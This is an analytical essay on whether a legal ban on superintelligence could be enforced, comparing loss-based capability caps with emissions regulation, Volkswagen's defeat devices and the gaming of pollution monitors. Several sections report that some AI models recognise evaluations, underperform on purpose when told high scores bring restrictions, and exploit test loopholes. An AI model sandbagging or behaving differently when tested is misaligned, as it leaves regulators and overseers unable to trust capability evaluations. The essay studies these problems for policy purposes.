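Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone. Developers could therefore eventually cross the limit, as they could under the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whereas the Act's ban is permanent. The arrangement is also voluntary, and Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a developer had complied, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in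 *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave the idea a broader purpose, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They argue that even a well-intentioned system could be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman name no number but suggest Pachocki's measure as a yardstick.

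Altman and Brockman want to limit the distance between AI and people, but loss isn't a very good measure of that distance because it has no useful human reference point. People are bad at guessing the next token, and quite modest language models already do it better. A person would score far worse on OpenAI's test than the models anyone is worried about.

### How loss compares with a stack reading

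Loss is still closer to a smokestack emissions reading than anything else in AI. It is defined exactly, and anyone with the model and the text can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Developers can also track it during pretraining, while they can still stop the run.

Loss is hard to compare across models because it is an average per token, and different models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total error of 900. If the first splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the second splits it into 900 longer tokens, its loss is 1.00. That gap is larger than the whole drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o on OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, the curve may understate the progress of those years. In principle, the problem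 is easy to fix by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

A model's loss also depends on the test text, whereas a gas analyzer gives the same reading for sulfur dioxide from any coal. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark covering 546 kinds of text, because a single figure for a mixed collection hides how well a model predicts each kind. OpenAI's text is all code, and newer models train on more code, so some critics suspect that the curve exaggerates recent progress. The text is also private, so other companies can't run the test. If OpenAI published the text, later models could train on it and the test would be worthless.

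Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve on December 4. Anthropic measured its models on its own code, so nobody can compare its figures with another company's, and a law can't set one limit for both. Larsen and colleagues don't think this problem is serious, since a competent third party could build a single secret test for all companies. They are probably right, though nobody has built one yet.

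Training after pretraining poses a more serious difficulty. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. First, loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results, teaching it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Second, companies can game the measure. Third, a limit based on it could push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous path. A common worry is that reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever earns the reward, including methods its developer never wanted.

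A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o the same as o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. In Kaplan's figures, both have a loss of about 0.904. But The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while o1 scores 142.5. If Anthropic's scale resembles Epoch's, that difference equals about a year of progress by the leading companies.

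OpenAI's curve has a longer stretch of the same kind. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length. The possible tokenizer error makes the exact comparison uncertain, but hardly anyone would call the two models equally capable.

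A regulator who knows how much sulfur is in a plant's fuel knows the most sulfur the plant can emit. No comparable measurement sets an upper limit on an AI model's capability. A developer can measure a model's loss after pretraining and then make the model much more capable, and the recorded loss won't reflect the change.

A developer could game a cap on loss by making a model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite. Inspectors would notice that trick, but subtler versions could be hard to tell from honest engineering. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or train on text that happens to raise the measured loss. Inspectors would need to read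 the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to find out whether it had hidden ability.

### How much would a cap leave uncontrolled?

Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, tried to estimate how much progress happens at a fixed loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and the largest was more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. Ivanov measured each underlying base model's loss with a correction for tokenizers, then fitted a straight-line formula:

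Epoch index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The estimated yearly gain for models with the same loss, c, was 6.9 index points (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is 52 percent (interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. If the result carried over to a cap, freezing loss would remove about half of the yearly progress.

The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in index scores. Ivanov also measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice of material made little difference to the main result. This gives some support to OpenAI's curve, which depends on code alone.

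But 19 models is a small sample, and newer models tend to have both lower loss and better post-training, so it is hard to separate their effects. When Ivanov changed the method more drastically, for example by looking at models from only one company, the estimate moved more, though 52 percent stayed within the margin of error. The sample includes none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that would be the main targets of a limit, and none of the models in it were built under a cap. A company that couldn't lower its loss would presumably put more money and talent into everything else, which is why Ivanov treats half as the most a cap could slow progress and calls it "far from given" that the result transfers at all.

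Even on the central estimate, a company could obey a fixed limit for two years while its models gained about 14 points on the index. That is slightly more than the best open-weight models gained in one year without any limit. An emissions rule with the same defect would let a plant's pollution keep rising while the monitor's reading stayed at the legal limit.

### Why some people still want the measure

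Few supporters of a perplexity limit think it would be enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the analysts who found the recent acceleration, welcomed OpenAI's data and described perplexity as "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Mowshowitz calls the metric highly useful, though he thinks it misses at least half the picture. He thinks it wouldn't matter much at first if figures from different companies weren't comparable, because the most valuable information is how fast each company's own models are improving.

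Supporters of a limit on a model's loss often compare it with a cap on training compute, which misses gains in training efficiency. A more efficient training method can lower a model's loss without using more compute, so a loss limit would catch the improvement. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity, a measure based on loss, "directionally much better than just compute" because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent speedup in AI research.

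Larsen and colleagues favor a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. They think gross cheating would probably be discovered, and that companies could amend the standard as its weaknesses appeared. Their main reservation is that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use at full scale. If someone stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could jump quickly. They also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the limit.

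This is a reasonable case for limiting the speed of AI progress. If the aim is to give safety research time to catch up, halving that progress helps a lot, and an error of a few months may be tolerable. But a ban on superintelligence aims to keep anyone from ever reaching a certain level, and the remaining progress would eventually reach it.

### Following a trend and certifying a limit

Researchers can follow the trend in AI capability well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, describes how to use the scores to forecast progress and detect sudden accelerations. METR found such an acceleration in OpenAI's loss data. Both methods draw on many models, so a mistake about one model does little harm. Neither requires anyone to know what a score means in absolute terms, as long as the scale stays roughly the same from one model to the next.

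An official certifying that a particular model is below a legal limit can't rely on averages in this way. If the limit were 180 on Epoch's index and the model scored 178, its true value could be above or below the limit. That alone wouldn't make the law unworkable. The Acid Rain Program works with imperfect monitors because the law treats their readings as the plant's emissions. Congress could likewise declare that any model above a given score on a given test is superintelligent, and companies would then know which models were banned. But while a recorded ton of sulfur dioxide corresponds to roughly a ton of gas in the air, nobody knows what a score of 180 corresponds to, or whether the danger would rise gradually as scores approached it.

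Tests are also much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. While OpenAI was testing Astra's ability to attack software, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. This clearly showed that it could hack into computers, which is one of the precursors that the Act lists. If Astra had failed the test, that would have been much weaker evidence that it could not hack. Another evaluator might have succeeded with better tools, more computing time or a little extra training, and some models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

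A prosecutor could therefore sometimes prove that a company had built a forbidden system, at least where the law names a specific ability such as hacking. The Act's new department would have a harder task, because it would have to approve each advanced system before release. Its main evidence that a system was safe to approve would be that nobody had yet managed to make it do anything forbidden.

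## What happens when the measured party can game the test?

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and even weaker evidence if the company or the model can influence the result. Environmental regulators have faced this problem many times, most famously with Volkswagen.

### How Volkswagen passed

Starting with model year 2007, the EPA cut cars' permitted emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog, by more than 90 percent. The new limit was especially hard for diesels to meet. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that reducing a diesel engine's NOx tends to increase its soot, and that tuning the engine for better fuel economy raises NOx.

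Volkswagen admitted, in a statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, that its managers realized in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met the emissions limit and still attracted enough American buyers. Its engineers instead wrote software to recognize the emissions test, an idea borrowed from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. Some of the engineers objected, but at a meeting that November a head of engine development told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

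The test was easy to recognize because the EPA publishes it so that any laboratory can repeat it. A technician puts the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and drives it through a fixed sequence of speeds. *How They Did It*, a study of the software by Contag, Li and colleagues, reports that the standard city sequence lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The engine's computer already tracked time and distance, so it could check whether the drive matched the sequence. If the drive matched, the car ran its emission controls properly. Otherwise the car switched to a mode in which the controls did much less, and its NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

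In 2012, parts began to fail in some Volkswagen customers' cars. The company's engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which overstressed the exhaust system. They responded by making the software better at recognizing tests, partly by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which doesn't happen during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during routine maintenance and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

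The cheating worked differently in larger engines, which clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Audi's engineers programmed them to inject less of it in ordinary driving than during tests. A car that complied all the time would have needed a bigger urea tank and therefore a smaller trunk.

Volkswagen sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States between 2009 and 2015. Scientific American reported that the company also admitted that 11 million of its diesels worldwide used the software.

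### How outsiders found out

The EPA had two ways of checking cars after they went on sale. Manufacturers tested used cars themselves, and the agency tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Neither check revealed what Volkswagen had done, and Yacobucci concludes that finding it required non-standard testing.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to do that testing, which measured diesel cars on real roads. They put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 (West Virginia Public Broadcasting, *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations*). They drove the cars on highways, in cities and up and down a mountain road in California, and took one of them to Washington State and back.

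Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on these routes and the other 5 to 20 times. On a dynamometer in a California state laboratory, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. The BMW generally met the limit on the road too, except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The engineers warned against generalizing from a sample of only three cars, but the gap between the Volkswagens' laboratory and road emissions still needs an explanation.

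The university received about $69,000 for the project, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The study showed regulators the discrepancy but not its cause, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults. Regulators learned the truth only after they threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee told California officials that the cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer, although the employee's superiors had given instructions to conceal this. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later.

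### Meeting the letter of the rule

Cary Coglianese, a law professor who co-wrote the 2002 workshop summary on performance standards, thinks the Volkswagen scandal exposed a weakness in such standards generally. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, he argues that a performance standard "can only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes". The economic case for these standards is that firms are free to find the cheapest way to comply. The same freedom lets a firm look for the cheapest way to pass the test, which may not involve complying.

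A firm can game a test without committing fraud. American carmakers once had to show that their airbags protected a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. They met the standard with airbags that inflated with enough force for a person of that size, and some of those airbags killed children and small adults in minor accidents. Regulators eventually required dummies of several sizes. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese adds that the first child-resistant medicine bottles met the standard but were so hard to open that frustrated adults left the caps off.

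European diesels fall between the airbags and Volkswagen. After the scandal broke, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 percent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times that limit. According to the University of Michigan LSA, the manufacturers claimed that legal exemptions covered the devices responsible. Some exemptions are legitimate, since a car may need to protect its engine on a steep climb. But the regulators had written a test that an entire industry could pass with cars that polluted far more in normal use.

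In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) accepts that firms can game any kind of rule and doesn't want governments to abandon performance standards. But the danger, Coglianese writes, is greatest when performance "cannot be adequately defined, measured, or monitored". Under a ban on superintelligence, performance would be hard to define, measure and monitor.

A ban would also reverse the usual incentive in AI testing. Today a company wants high scores because they attract customers, so critics mostly worry that it has trained its models to do well on the benchmarks. Under a legal limit, the company would want its best model to score just below that limit. Nobody has much experience with AI companies trying to score low, though regulators have plenty with polluters trying to get low emissions readings.

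### What happens when monitors are predictable

Even if Volkswagen is unusually dishonest, several field studies suggest that milder gaming is common, particularly where polluters know when or how they will be measured.

The United States measures fine particles in the air at more than 1,200 sites. Many sites use filters that someone has to collect and take to a laboratory, so the EPA lets hundreds of them take a sample only one day in six. This cuts the annual cost of a site from about $41,000 to $21,000, in the agency's 1993 figures. The EPA publishes the sampling dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to study pollution on the other five days.

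The satellite detected 1.6 percent less particle pollution around these sites on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap rose to more than 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit. Zou found no gap at sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that sampled every sixth day went out of service. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the pattern is hard to explain without strategic behavior. Local governments seem to have contributed. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue a warning asking people to pollute less.

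Continuous monitoring leaves no scheduled test to prepare for, but an owner may still control the monitor. In July 2014, China tightened its limits on sulfur dioxide from coal plants, which already had continuous monitors in their stacks. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic meter to 200 in most regions and to 50 in the most polluted and populous "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with satellite readings of the air around the plants. The study concentrated on isolated plants so that the satellite would mostly detect emissions from the plant being studied.

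| Region | New limit | Change reported by stack monitors | Change detected by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 mg/m³ | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 mg/m³ | −40% | About zero |

(The study gives the changes in log points, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.)

The two instruments' readings roughly matched where the limit was easier to meet but differed where it was strict. Karplus and colleagues call manipulation plausible but don't claim to have proved it. The key-region result depends on only 190 monthly observations, and some plants may have shifted production to boilers that had no monitor. Still, the plants had a motive to falsify data, because the penalty for doing so had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit. The American Acid Rain Program uses similar monitors, but outside testers check them against separate equipment.

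The Chinese government automated its city air monitors to counter suspected tampering by local officials, and different cities made the switch on different days. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and after each switch. Reported concentrations of coarse particles immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed up, probably because the earlier readings had been too low rather than because the air had suddenly become dirtier.

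Hiring an auditor doesn't solve the problem if the polluter pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 percent of the plants exceeded the limit on particles, while the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors often reported a figure just below the limit. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the market to give auditors a reason to be accurate. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then cut their pollution.

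Each of these studies depended on a second measurement that the polluter or its auditor could not control. Without the satellites, the Chinese plants' own monitors would have been the best record available.

### When nobody programmed the cheating

Volkswagen engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, and managers approved it. Prosecutors could later reconstruct who had decided what, and anyone on the team could have told the EPA the true emissions. An AI model might cheat on its tests without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

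A model can game a test because developers don't write its behavior line by line, and training can produce habits that nobody chose. Test questions often look different from ordinary requests, so a model can sometimes recognize a test and may respond differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". They call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately scores below its real ability.

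The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, treats evaluation awareness as a present problem. Some models can now tell a test from actual use and change their behavior to suit, according to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the report's conclusion that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct". One reason is that models more often exploit loopholes in the tests.

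The review also covers sandbagging. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers told models that a high score on an evaluation of dangerous capabilities might lead to restrictions, and some models then underperformed. A ban would create a similar situation, since a model that scored too high would be illegal. The result shows that some models can underperform in this way, but because the researchers mentioned the restrictions, it doesn't show how often this happens when nobody mentions them.

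Evaluation awareness also matters less for some tests than for others. If a model becomes more polite when it notices that it is in a safety test, the results misrepresent its usual behavior but don't hide any ability. A ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do, so the main concern is that models will underperform on tests of ability, and there is less evidence of that.

Even if models rarely underperform in tests without anyone planning it, those cases could be hard to prosecute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act punishes intentional and reckless violations, but a company could honestly submit a misleading score, and a prosecutor might find no one who had been reckless. A dishonest company could also train a model to underperform and then blame an accident of training.

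Finding the cause by examining the product itself is also harder for an AI model than for a car. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software for Volkswagen's trick and flagged 406 of them as containing a potential defeat device. They also identified a simpler, timer-based device in a Fiat. They could do this because engineers had written the software as explicit instructions, and technical documents describing it had leaked to car enthusiasts. An AI model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Researchers can work out what some of these numbers do, but they can't yet reliably search a model for abilities it didn't show in a test.

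### Why a low score sets no upper limit

A test can badly underestimate a model even when the model isn't sandbagging, because the evaluator may not have drawn out everything it can do. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation."

Part of this gap is ordinary bad luck, which statistics can handle. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 2 percent of attempts. An evaluator who lets it try ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no success at all:

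chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − success rate)^n = 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

A user who lets the same model try 200 times has a 98 percent chance of at least one success. If the user can easily check whether an attack worked, one success may be enough.

The evaluator can at least work out how wrong the result might be. If ten attempts all fail, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 26 percent. If 300 attempts all fail, that upper limit drops to about 1 percent. These figures assume that each attempt is independent. A tester can put a margin of error on a gas reading using the same principle.

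No such formula exists for the rest of the gap. The 1 percent figure applies to that model with those instructions, those tools and that much time per attempt. If someone gives the model better tools next month, its success rate could be 1 percent or 60 percent, and the 300 failures are very little help in predicting which.

Stack tests can miss emissions too. A test done while a boiler is running normally won't measure what it emits during a start-up or a malfunction. But the sulfur in the fuel still limits how much sulfur dioxide the boiler can emit, and a regulator has no comparable upper bound on what a model can do.

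Evaluators can narrow the gap, for example by giving the model the best available tools and some extra training on the task. This is worth doing because it makes a low score more convincing, but it can't account for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Would outside measurement work for AI?

Regulators caught Volkswagen, one of the world's largest carmakers, after a small team with a modest budget exposed its cheating. Satellite data has also revealed gaming by power plants and cities. An optimist could argue that a ban on superintelligence may only need its own version of the portable monitor.

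The portable monitor worked because a car emits NOx whenever it drives, whether or not anyone is testing it. The engineers measured the same gas that the law limited, in the same units, so they could compare their highway readings directly with the legal limit. They also didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test the cars, because the cars were on sale to the public.

A large AI project also leaves physical traces. It needs chips, buildings and electricity, and outsiders can detect some of these from satellite images and company accounts. But these are only the inputs to a model, and two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in ability. An inspector who found an undeclared data center would have good reason to ask questions but would still know little about how capable its models were.

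Released models are easier to check. Outsiders can test a commercial model much as the West Virginia engineers tested a Jetta, although the company controls access and can change the model at any time. If the company has published the model's weights, outsiders can test it with any tools they like, for as long as they like. Outside testing could work quite well against a company that sold a forbidden system while claiming it was legal.

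It would work much less well against a company that kept a forbidden system for its own use. An AI that automates AI research is valuable even if no customer ever uses it. Outsiders might notice the company's products improving suspiciously fast, but they would struggle to tell whether a forbidden system or a talented staff was responsible. The best source would probably be an employee, as it eventually was at Volkswagen, but employees may not know what the model can do if it underperforms in their tests too.

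More basically, emissions law limits only what a car releases, while a ban on superintelligence forbids the ability itself. A car that could emit 35 times the limit but never does causes no excess pollution, so it doesn't matter that instruments find none. A model could have the forbidden ability for months before anyone used it, and during that time there would be nothing like emissions to measure.

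## Does harm rise gradually with capability?

Even if evaluators could measure an AI model's capability as accurately as a stack monitor measures sulfur dioxide, legislators would need to know how harm changes with capability to set a good limit. If harm rises gradually, a model slightly over the limit is slightly more dangerous than one at the limit. But if there is little harm up to some unknown point and catastrophe beyond it, exceeding the limit slightly could be as bad as exceeding it by a lot.

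### How air regulators price a ton of pollution

A dose-response relation describes how the amount of harm changes with the amount of exposure. One of the best-studied examples is for fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across and small enough to get deep into the lungs. Power plants emit some of these particles directly, and more form in the air from sulfur dioxide.

Researchers can't ethically make people breathe dirty air for years, so they compare people who already live with different amounts of pollution. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels* (Boogaard, Crouse and colleagues, 2024) reviews three large projects of this kind. The biggest, led by Francesca Dominici of Harvard, followed 68.5 million older Americans in Medicare, the federal health insurance program, between 2000 and 2016. About 27 million of them died. The team estimated particle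 levels for each square kilometer of the country, assigned each person the annual average for their zip code, and adjusted for differences such as age, race, poverty and local smoking rates. The risk of death was 3 to 4 percent higher for each additional 5 micrograms of particles per cubic meter of air. Five statistical methods gave nearly the same result.

This slope lets a regulator convert a change in pollution into a number of deaths. *Emulating causal dose-response relations between air pollutants and mortality*, a study of 74.5 million Medicare members over the same years, gives the formula:

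early deaths avoided per year = N × α × [(RR_high − 1) / RR_high − (RR_low − 1) / RR_low]

N is the number of people, α is the share who normally die each year, and the two RRs are the relative risks of death at the higher and lower pollution levels, compared with the cleanest tenth of the population. About 4.7 percent of the people in the study died each year. *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort* cites a finding that the risk of death was 2 percent higher at an average of 6.60 micrograms than in the cleanest tenth, at 4.35. Cutting pollution from 6.60 to 4.35 micrograms would therefore avoid about 930 early deaths a year per million older people.

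The last step is to connect deaths to tons. Suppose 10,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year raise the particle level by 0.02 micrograms for 10 million older people downwind. At 3.5 percent per 5 micrograms, their risk of death rises by 0.014 percent. About 470,000 of them would have died that year anyway, so the pollution causes about 66 more deaths, or one for every 150 tons. If the regulator values avoiding an early death at $10 million, each ton does about $66,000 of damage.

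The EPA used to publish dollar estimates based on this kind of reasoning. For a 2024 proposal on new power plant turbines, it estimated that cutting fine particles and ozone would bring long-term benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule, in January 2026, gave no such figure. The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" (The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026)). The estimates are uncertain, but omitting a benefit from the total has much the same effect as valuing it at zero.

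### Is any amount of fine particles safe?

The World Health Organization recommended in 2021 that annual averages stay at or below 5 micrograms. The United States lowered its limit from 12 to 9 in 2024. The Trump administration's EPA asked a federal appeals court to throw out the tighter limit, but the court refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

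The Medicare data suggest that even air well within the old limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter kills people. Dominici's team found that below that limit, the risk of death rose with pollution in a nearly straight line, with no threshold where the harm stopped. The slope was steeper there. Among people whose air met the limit, each additional 5 micrograms was associated with an 11 to 17 percent higher risk of death.

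The Canadian evidence is more mixed. A study of 7.1 million adults found a 4 percent higher risk for each 5 micrograms, and some of its analyses linked deaths to levels as low as 4 micrograms. But the researchers found no association among people exposed to less than 10 micrograms, who made up about 70 percent of the total. The results also differed between regions of Canada, and nobody could explain why.

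Boogaard and colleagues conclude that the three projects together show harm below the old American limit, and that seems right. The evidence is thinner near the bottom of the range because few people breathe air that clean, so a safe level of 3 micrograms would be hard to rule out.

This dispute matters less for the design of a law than it might seem to. Even if 4 micrograms were perfectly safe, harm would probably rise gradually above that level, so a town at 5 would have only slightly more deaths than a town at 4.

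### What a slope permits

Because harm rises roughly in a straight line with pollution, regulators can average pollution over time. Six months at 7 micrograms and six months at 11 do about as much damage as a year at 9, so it makes sense to limit the annual average. Trading a ton of emissions between Ohio and Texas also leaves deaths about the same, as long as similar numbers of people live downwind.

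Small measurement errors are also tolerable when harm rises gradually. The coal plant in the earlier example emitted 280 tons more than its 13,000 allowances covered. At one early death for every 150 tons, the excess causes about two deaths on top of about 86. Two deaths are a serious harm, but 2 percent more pollution does about 2 percent more damage, so a monitor that reads 2 percent too low doesn't defeat the purpose of the law.

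### What changes if there is a cliff

People who want to ban superintelligence usually fear that harm will jump suddenly once capability passes some point. In the simplest model, an AI system does no harm while its capability is below a danger point, T, and causes a catastrophic loss, H, above it. In reality, weaker systems do some harm and a system above T might never use its abilities, but the model isolates the sudden jump in harm, which is the feature that matters here.

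If everyone knew T, legislators could set the limit a little below it. Since nobody does, suppose that T is equally likely to lie anywhere from 180 to 280 on a capability index. These numbers are invented, although the best current models score about 174 on Epoch's index. For a limit L within that range:

expected harm = (L − 180) / 100 × H

The table compares this expected harm, which legislators could calculate in advance, with what would happen if T turned out to be 220 and someone built a model at the limit.

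| Limit | Expected harm before anyone knows T | Actual harm if T is 220 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | None |
| 190 | 10% of H | None |
| 200 | 20% of H | None |
| 219 | 39% of H | None |
| 220 | 40% of H | H |
| 230 | 50% of H | H |

A limit of 190 carries a 10 percent chance of having passed T, and each further point adds 1 percent of H to the expected harm. So although the actual harm jumps at T, the expected harm rises as smoothly as deaths from fine particles. Legislators can therefore reason about a margin of safety without knowing where T is. Lowering the limit from 190 to 185 halves the risk. Raising the limit by a point makes sense only if the benefits of slightly better AI are worth more than 1 percent of H, which is very unlikely if H is human extinction.

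The emissions model therefore works better than one might expect for choosing a limit. It works much worse once the law is in force, first because regulators can learn less from experience. Air pollution researchers estimate the slope from deaths that have already happened, and more data improve the estimate. Below T there is no catastrophe to study, so if developers reach 190 safely, they learn only that T is higher than 190. T could then be anywhere from 190 to 280, so the next ten points carry a risk of 10 in 90, or 11 percent. If they reach 230 safely, the next ten points carry a risk of 20 percent. In this model each safe step makes the next one riskier, even though a company would naturally cite its clean record as evidence of safety.

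The model assumes a danger point exists, but the risk of each step can still rise without that assumption. Suppose the developers start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that no danger point exists. After reaching 230 safely, they should raise that to 67 percent, so the clean record is somewhat reassuring. But the next ten points carry a 6.7 percent risk, compared with 5 percent for the first ten.

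Averaging and trading also stop working. A power plant that emits 10,000 tons one year and 14,000 the next does about as much damage as one that emits 12,000 tons in both. But if T is 220, a company that builds a model at 170 one year and another at 230 the next causes a catastrophe, even though the average is 200. A cautious company that stops 20 points below the limit can't usefully sell those points to a competitor.

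Finally, one crossing by anyone is enough. If each of six developers has a 1 percent chance of crossing T in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 5.9%

Over ten years the combined risk is 45 percent. This assumes that the risks are independent, as they might be if each developer could make its own mistakes. If all six carefully stopped at 190 and the only uncertainty was about T, they would either all be safe or all be past T, and the combined risk would still be 10 percent. Five careful developers do nothing to reduce the damage that a sixth causes by passing T, whereas five clean plants make up for a good part of what a dirty sixth plant emits.

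This is why Scher argues that a halt has to cover every country. In that analysis, a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point.

### Experiments with an unknown threshold

An unknown threshold also makes it harder for people to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, where 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played a game for real money in groups of ten. Climate change inspired the game, but the researchers didn't tell the students.

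Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip a student bought paid all ten members of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost each member €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a certain number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, only one group in ten reduced the risk, to 93 percent, and it suffered the catastrophe anyway. On average, groups with the uncertain threshold proposed to buy 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

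The students' incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 135 chips, the tenth can avoid a €15 loss by spending €6 on the last 15 chips. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the risk of that loss by one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only 20 cents to the student who buys it, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the payment. It is worth €2 to the group, so every student would like someone else to buy it.

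A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. For these prices, the theory predicts that cooperation should become possible when the range is no wider than 15.8 chips:

widest range that allows cooperation = loss / (price of a chip − payment per chip) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this by adding three intermediate ranges.

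| Where the threshold could be | Results for ten groups |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | Four removed the risk completely; the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided the catastrophe |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided the catastrophe |
| 100 to 200 | One reduced the risk to 93% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. If this is a guide to AI, somewhat better estimates of T might not help much, because developers and governments might need to know T quite precisely before fear alone would hold them back.

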